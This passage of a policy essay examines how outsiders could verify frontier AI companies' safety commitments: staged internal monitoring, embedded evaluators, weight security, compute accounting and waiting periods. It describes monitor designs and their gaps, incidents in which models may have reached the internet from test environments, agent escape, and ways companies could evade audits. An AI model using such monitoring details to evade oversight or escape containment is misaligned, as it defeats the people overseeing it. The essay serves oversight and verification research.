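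The need to keep these defenses secret from thieves is a reason to let an auditor see the details in private, but it doesn't justify leaving the public without an independent opinion on the security level the company has reached.

### Internal monitoring is better checked than expected

OpenAI's description of its monitoring changed a good deal after the Hugging Face incident. Until then it had concentrated on the internal uses and training runs that it considered most dangerous. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring efforts "were not applied to all inference and training runs using tools". The new system works in stages:

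1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and its available reasoning.
3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

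OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds a problem, so an agent could keep working for about an hour even if everyone met the targets. The new rule for the last step is still an improvement. In June, the staff on call looked into an alarm and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have needed to show that the alarm was false, though the same staff could still make the same mistake.

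OpenAI published more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models in an environment without internet access. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These claims are precise, and an evaluator could test the last one by timing it, but so far they are all self-attested.

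Anthropic divides its monitoring into checks after the event and controls that block an action, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes. Its August Risk Report makes fairly modest claims for these measures, rating catastrophic harm from a model with hidden, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

In 2025 it was reasonable to expect that commitments about internal deployment would rest mainly on the company's word. That is now only partly true, because outsiders have tested some of them. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring in March is stronger evidence than a favorable review of documents, because METR had a real chance to find faults and did. OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced in November, also include its monitoring systems.

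Outsiders still have to take a company's word for how much of its internal use is monitored, and even an excellent monitor catches nothing in the use it doesn't cover. OpenAI had such a gap in coverage before the summer, and the public learned about it only because OpenAI admitted it after an incident.

Anthropic also controls when it has to disclose a dangerous internal model. It promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly. Because the 30 days start with that determination and not with the model's first use, Anthropic could keep the promise and still leave the public uninformed for months if it were slow to reach a conclusion.

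### Money, managers and staff

Promises about resources are the hardest to test because they rarely include a number. Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, responsible for ensuring that the policy has sufficient resources. Nobody can show that Anthropic broke this promise without first deciding how much is sufficient.

The few figures that companies publish are their own estimates, such as OpenAI's figure of 20% for the compute used by monitoring. OpenAI adds that the figure varies substantially between kinds of work. It does not promise to keep using that much compute, and a monitor that uses less might be just as good.

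A milestone can be easier to check than a budget, but meeting it may show little. On April 2, 2026, Anthropic recorded that it had achieved its goal of launching its ambitious research projects, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic itself judged that it had done so. The records an outsider would need do exist. METR saw figures on staffing and training compute, but it was studying how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

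The companies also give their leaders most of the power over safety decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already create. This restriction is valuable because a company could use that argument to justify almost anything. But management decides how heavily the case depends on it, and the public can't read the board's minutes.

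OpenAI's leadership has the final say too. Google added a governance section in April, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "thin". Anthropic therefore gives outsiders more rules to check than Google does, though outsiders have seen little evidence that either company follows its rules.

Anthropic promises that staff can report a possible breach of its policy to more than one person, that they will be protected from retaliation, and that their reports will be investigated promptly. Its board gets an update every quarter. In March 2026, Anthropic also published a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. An annual count of complaints and their outcomes would let outsiders see whether anyone uses these channels, although a low number would be hard to interpret.

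A former employee could disprove Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement agreements by producing a single contract. The promise also leaves staff free to disclose that such a clause exists. The promise not to retaliate is harder to disprove, because a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal, as the dispute at OpenAI showed.

Companies have even more discretion over incident reporting. If Anthropic confirms a breach of its policy that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell its board but only "may" tell the public. The board could therefore know about a serious breach without the public being told. OpenAI's governance framework has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, and legal duties apply to the most serious ones. Outsiders can't tell how many less serious incidents a company leaves unreported.

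### When would a company stop?

Anthropic's current promises to delay development depend on what its competitors are doing. These promises cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is to double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, so two years' progress in one year would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

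| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument for safety | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their safety |
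| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close, and their safety is weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three, though Anthropic doesn't list it. It may be the most likely situation. The leading companies often release models within weeks of one another, and most of their safety claims are self-attested. A company that can't verify its competitors' safety will seldom have strong evidence that all of them are safe, so the promise in the second row may never take effect. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

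Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Its chief executive, Amodei, makes a broader statement in his November essay. He believes AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". No outsider could check this in advance, since it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

Companies do sometimes slow down. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. Many projects involving Astra were still on hold on August 18. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

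Anyone can check at least part of the second pause. Customers would notice the same day if Anthropic released a new advanced model to the public, but not if it went on training stronger models or using them internally.

So promises to stop training or internal use rest on the company's word, but promises to stop releases don't rest on it entirely. The company can also decide when a voluntary pause ends.

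### Clauses that let a company change its mind

An auditor can report that a company broke a promise, but not if the company has changed the promise first. The frameworks allow this in several ways:

- **Rewriting the policy.** At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.
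- **Reporting a deviation afterward.** Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards in line with its latest Risk Report, or to track and report noteworthy changes. It generally does so in the next report.
- **Setting goals instead of commitments.** Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it.
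- **Responding to competitors.** OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The second clause can leave readers with outdated information for months. A Risk Report describes Anthropic's practices as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If Anthropic dropped a safeguard the day after that date, the public might not find out for about seven months. Anthropic says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but Anthropic itself judges whether they do.

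*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* presents OpenAI's competitor clause as a sign of growing commercial pressure. But OpenAI says it would make an adjustment under the clause only after rigorously confirming that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, and concluding that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

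Uncertainty about competitors therefore has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI needs good evidence about a competitor before it may relax its safeguards, so it should keep them if it is unsure. Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, which means it may continue when that evidence is lacking. Better ways to verify safety claims would make Anthropic's promise more demanding, but could make OpenAI's exception easier to use.

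*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, argues that people had misunderstood earlier versions of the policy. Those versions easily gave the impression that the company had bound itself, but it had always been able to revise them, and it had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, version 3.0 made an existing weakness more visible.

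GovAI partly agrees. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. It values the new Roadmap and Risk Reports but finds that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting anything in return.

The honesty argument is a good reason to drop a promise that nobody intends to keep, but a weaker reason to let a change take effect on the day it is published. A customer who chose a developer for its pledge to pause, or an employee who joined because of it, would have no time to object before the change took effect.

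## How could the weakest commitments be made checkable?

Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points out that a long report can still be incomplete. Four kinds of promise about what happens inside a company are backed by only weak evidence today, and outsiders could get better evidence for all of them.

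| Commitment | Evidence outsiders need | Who could collect it | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internal deployment | Logs of which models ran, for whom and for what purpose | Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff at Anthropic, and a pilot at OpenAI | Assurance that the logs cover every machine, and a legal right to stay |
| Security of model weights | Results of attacks on the defenses, and records of who has access | Security firms and government agencies | Tests with private results | A published opinion on which attackers the defenses would stop |
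| Resources for safety work | Shares of computing power and staff time | Auditors | Company estimates | Agreed categories, and an audit of the figures |
| Delay or halt of training | Records that account for every large group of chips | Auditors, with help from cloud companies | Company announcements | A full inventory of chips, and a definition of the run that is on hold |

### Evaluators inside the company

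To check limits on internal deployment, someone has to see how staff use a model before its public release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work with access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

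Such a team could pick sessions at random from the company's log of model use and check whether each one stayed within the rules. It could also question the staff involved and test whether the monitors would have caught a violation. Six people can read only a small part of the log. If staff and agents started 50,000 sessions a day and the team read 100, it would see 0.2% of them. It would need AI tools to search the rest, but METR found such tools unreliable when it investigated the Hugging Face incident.

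*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

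The point about authority is the strongest of these. METR has criticized Anthropic in public despite its social ties, but it could check very little after losing access. A contract could reduce this problem by fixing the length of the evaluators' stay and requiring the company to announce if it ends early. A law would do more, and Amodei's November essay proposes requiring all frontier developers to host embedded evaluators.

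Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent of the company they evaluate and to hold no equity in it. It has also brought in Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it may have more to lose from an alarming report than a nonprofit would. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report.

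Evaluators also need to leave evidence that others can use. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes. A METR employee who finds a gap in a monitor could save the inputs that exposed it, so another evaluator can rerun them after the repair.

### Attacking the defenses

A company that promises to protect its weights could let an outside team try to steal them, or a decoy file with the same protection. Readers can judge the result only if they know how many attackers there were, how long they had and what access they were given. "An outside firm tested our security" could mean that two people spent a week testing the company's website. A useful report would say, for example, that eight specialists with three months and one employee's password failed to reach the decoy. An auditor could then give an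 opinion on which of RAND's security levels the company meets.

Security firms can imitate criminals and many insiders. But only a government agency is likely to know how the leading cyber powers operate, so one would probably have to run the tests for the highest security levels. The agency might be reluctant to reveal its methods to a company, or to tell the public that a leading American developer had failed.

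An auditor could use access records to test Anthropic's belief that only a few employees might be able to steal a model.

Staff can also expose some false claims about security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that whistleblower programs suit security practices that plainly affect people's daily work, though it mainly studies rules on models, data and code, which do not necessarily cover a company's general security. If a company says that nobody can open the weights without a colleague's approval, everyone who works with the weights knows whether that is true, but far fewer people would notice a badly configured firewall.

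### Counting computing power

A promise of "sufficient resources" for safety becomes easier to check if the company publishes how it divides its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a way to do this, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, who ran it, when, on what kind of chip and, where relevant, with which model and data.
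2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.
3. AI systems and people sort the jobs into those that could make AI more capable and those that couldn't. The company also estimates how much of its computing power stood idle.
4. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.
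5. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

In one invented example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research that improves capabilities, 19% for serving customers, and 4% for other research. If the company chose to slow down, it might cut capabilities research to 19% and raise the share for serving customers to 51% and for other research to 11%.

The common unit matters because chips differ so much. Suppose a newer chip does three times as much work per hour as an H100. If safety researchers get 100,000 hours on H100s and capabilities researchers get 100,000 hours on the newer chips, the safety researchers have half the chip-hours but only a quarter of the computing power.

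Sorting the jobs is harder. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This rule makes it harder for a company to pass off ordinary research as safety work, but it may also make a company with a serious safety program look worse than it is.

One proposal for exposing mislabeling is to publish descriptions of about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power each one uses. If mislabeled projects use 10% of the computing power in that category, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to 45% if they use only 2%. Even when the sample includes one, a reader still has to recognize from the description that it is mislabeled.

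Dean and Larsen want companies to include the figures first in their SB 53 frameworks and later in financial disclosures or another channel where a false statement carries real liability. The chief executive and board would then have reason to make sure the figures were right.

An annual total might not show when the work took place. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows, but they are a reason for companies to report their safety computing often and to show where any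 increase came from.

No accounting system can show that the research was good, because a company could use 11% of its computing power on safety experiments and learn nothing from them.

### Has the training run started?

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) from November to January at the earliest. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve security safeguards and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

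This promise may be the easiest of the four to check, because a frontier training run is hard to hide from someone with full records. It occupies thousands of chips for months, uses a lot of electricity and involves many people. An auditor with the company's job logs, cloud bills and a list of its data centers could look for any job large enough to be the delayed run. If the company keeps training transcripts, the auditor could also check when the run began.

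The company would first have to define the training run it was promising to delay. Otherwise, it could start training a slightly smaller model, call it an experiment, and later expand it into the larger one. A limit on the size of any single training job would prevent this, as long as the auditor also added up the sizes of jobs that built on one another.

Even a delay confirmed by an auditor may achieve little if other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the figure is slightly too low. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland warns that software improvements can pile up during such a delay and produce a sudden jump once training resumes. To tell whether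 a company has slowed down, an auditor would therefore have to look at its research computing as well as its largest training run.

### A 60-day wait, worked through

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it would mean to "pace" AI development. One of Amodei's November proposals is specific enough to test. For an initial 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days as a trial.

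#### Starting the clock

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait Anthropic promises absurdly short. The wait, as he quotes the promise, begins "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". But training has several stages, and developers save many versions of a model along the way, so staff could use a nearly finished version for weeks before the wait began.

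A rule that outsiders could check needs two dates:

- The *ban* begins when any saved version beats the company's strongest cleared model by a fixed margin on agreed tests.
- The *clock* begins when the developer publishes a fingerprint of the finished weights and an evaluator confirms that training has ended.

Suppose a saved version exceeds the margin on March 1 and training ends on April 10. The ban applies from March 1, and the 60-day wait runs from April 10 to June 9. If the ban had begun only when training ended, staff could have used almost the full capabilities of the new model for 40 days. If the wait had started on March 1, it would have ended on April 30, 20 days after the model was finished. Any further training that raised the model's capabilities by more than the margin would restart the wait.

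During the wait, the company could still test the model and use it for safety research, since the purpose of waiting is to find problems before the model helps build its successor.

#### Breaking the promise unseen

| How a company could break the promise | Check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use an unfinished version before the ban begins | Evaluators test saved versions every week | Up to a week without a test, and tests that miss what the model can do |
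| Claim that training ended earlier than it did | A dated fingerprint in a public log | None for the finished weights, if the hash function is sound and the log is honest |
| Run the model under an older model's name | Trusted hardware attests to the weights on research servers | Nobody has shown this publicly for a frontier model |
| Label capabilities research as safety research | Evaluators read a random sample of jobs and question staff | Much research serves both purposes |
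| Use chips that the evaluators don't know about | Compute accounting, checked against purchases, cloud bills and power use | A small cluster could fit within the margin of error |
| Use the public version of the model, or have a contractor do so | Evaluators search company and contractor accounts | Personal accounts, and work the company buys from others |
| Save the model's answers and train on them after the wait | Evaluators trace the source of training data | Staff can remember an idea without leaving a record |

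An access control could prevent some of these violations. Research servers could block any weights whose fingerprint is on a banned list, and attestation could show that the servers are running that control. To load those weights anyway, the company would have to evade the control, which is harder to excuse as a mistake.

The barrier has no effect on servers the evaluators don't know about. Lifland considers compute accounting necessary, or at least highly desirable, for checking this kind of wait, because evaluators have to confirm that the known chips are doing what the company says and that there are no others. They also have to distinguish internal work from customers' work, and make sure that research done through the public product is not brought back into the company.

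Dean and Larsen think extra measures could keep the error in compute accounting to about 6%, even if a company was trying hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them, enough to run 7,500 copies of the new model even if each copy needed eight chips. An error of 6% may be tolerable when an auditor is checking whether capabilities research has fallen from 64% to 19%, but not when a company has promised not to use a model at all.

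Banning public release during the wait would mostly close the gap left by the public product. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls a wait that covers both internal and external use "uniform". A uniform wait would cost the company sales and keep customers from a better product, so developers would be more likely to resist it.

#### What would a company gain by cheating?

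Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model from Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, and find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

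These forecasts are very uncertain and come from people who want a much greater slowdown. If the forecasts are roughly right, a company that secretly broke the promise could get months ahead of rivals who kept it. That lead could be worth billions of dollars, so the checks would have to be likely to catch the company.

Anthropic's 14-day trial would be a good opportunity to practice. The company could log the fingerprint of its next model on the day training ends, block that model from research accounts, and let METR inspect the block and the job logs. This would turn a self-attested promise into a partly audited one, though it would not rule out hidden chips. METR would need to see the logs as they came in, because a disclosure published every two weeks might not appear until the 14 days were over.

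### Six layers between rival states

Governments that agreed to limit AI would face the same problem with more at stake, since a state can hide data centers and pressure its citizens to stay silent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many methods for checking other states would also work for domestic rules.

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that:

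- the models and outputs a state declares came from the computation it says produced them
- those models, data and code pass the required tests
- the state has accounted for all the computing in its known data centers
- it has no hidden data centers, or large collections of scattered chips

A state that wanted to cheat would violate the part of the agreement where inspectors were least likely to catch it. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting a breach in each of three parts but a 30% chance in the fourth, they would have only about a 30% chance of catching a careful cheat.

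Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers, each with a way to check all four parts.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential checking | Some features are common, but there are unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with what the state declared | Some versions could fit existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware |
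| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report breaches confidentially | Ready to introduce, but with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and has precedents, but staff may lie well |
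| National intelligence | Spy agencies gather evidence by their own means | Already exists, but other states can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the other three until researchers make substantial progress.

The layers help because a breach goes undetected only if all of them miss it. If three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a breach and they fail independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will catch it. But independence is hard to guarantee. Network taps and analog sensors may both rely on small groups of computers that the two sides trust to analyze the data. If a fault in those computers had a 20% chance of disabling all three layers, the chance of catching the breach would fall to 70%.

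Baker and colleagues deal mainly with work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A secret training run would usually be that large, but someone who broke a 60-day wait might use fewer chips for less time. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might also catch these smaller violations. Sensors probably would not, because a small job could fall within their margin of error. Methods that rely on staff probably would not either, because too few people would need to know about the job.

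*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) also examines how states could check compliance with several possible agreements. IAPS, a research institute whose staff contributed to the study, says the study makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. That is sensible for an agreement between rivals, because a method that works only if both sides cooperate will fail when they most need it. The article *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could let states and companies show that they are following the rules without exposing their secrets.

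These designs still need realistic tests. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which experts try to get around a verification system. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed such exercises, pilot programs and funding among unmet needs.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter does not propose a particular treaty or inspection system.

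In September, the White House announced a smaller step, a US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but each government would still have to take the other's word for what had happened.

American officials may doubt that they have time to wait for anything better. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can slow down without losing its lead, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, but accepts that this could change if export controls failed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. On that view, tools for checking the agreement are needed well before negotiations end.

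### Would stronger checks do harm?

Giving outsiders access to a model adds people who could leak it and test environments from which it could escape. Anthropic's review in the summer found that models might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests involving an outside partner, Irregular. The models were running without the usual filters and monitoring. Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day. It now plans tighter controls over outside test environments, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

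This is a good reason to bring evaluators to the model instead of sending the model to them. METR's staff at Anthropic use company equipment on company premises, and six more people with access should add little risk if the company manages its staff's access well. If it doesn't, the evaluators may discover the problem. Network taps and chip features pose a greater danger, since a flaw in one design could expose many companies at once. Baker and colleagues also warn that such systems could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls them. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that the hardware makes possible.

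Companies may also focus on whatever the auditors count. A company judged by the share of computing power it gives to safety can move borderline projects into that category. Dean and Larsen note that this can happen without deliberate deception, as staff gradually interpret the definitions in the company's favor. The random project descriptions would help, as would changing some of the measures from year to year, though such changes make it harder to compare years. Neither would fully solve the problem, so auditors should also be free to report that a company has met its target in a pointless way.

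Checks also cost money, and large companies can afford them more easily. A high-assurance audit at $5 million a year would take 1% of annual revenue at a developer that brings in $500 million, but only 0.01% at one that brings in $50 billion. Lawmakers can limit the burden by exempting smaller companies, as the Illinois audit requirement does. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitoring could apply only above a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips. A company just over a threshold would still pay a larger share of its revenue than the leaders, so public funding for its first audits might be justified.

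The most serious objection is that a weak check can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop worrying. Gyges suspects that embedding METR would do this. A fixed scope, a stated margin of error and a list of what the evaluators could not see would reduce the danger, but many people will read only the headline. Courts can provide some protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm. A developer that had passed every audit would then have a financial reason to keep looking for dangers the auditors had missed.

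### Claims that will still need expert judgement

Better logs and sensors could show that a company waited 60 days, but not that 60 days was long enough. Whether it was long enough depends on how quickly testers can find problems nobody has thought of yet, and on how much risk society should accept. A proof would need an exact specification of "enough", and experts don't agree on one.

Several other claims have the same limit:

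- **The safety research was worthwhile.** Its value may not be clear for years, and some good experiments fail.
- **The defenses would stop a hostile state.** The state's best methods are secret, so no test can include them all.
- **A project was not aimed at improving capabilities.** Logs show what people did, but not always why they did it.
- **The remaining risk is acceptable.** Even people who agree on the probabilities can disagree about which risks are worth taking.

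Auditors can examine these claims, but no signature or proof can settle them. Lifland thinks today's methods of assessing risk make contested judgements about blocking models unavoidable, but would still rather give the government the power to block them than leave the decision to the companies.

Experts can make their judgements easier to test later by publishing forecasts. An evaluator who calls a company's containment adequate could also publish a forecast, such as a 10% chance that an agent will escape from a test environment in the next six months. One escape would not prove the forecast wrong, but after 50 such forecasts, readers could see whether escapes had happened in about five cases, as predicted, or in 20.
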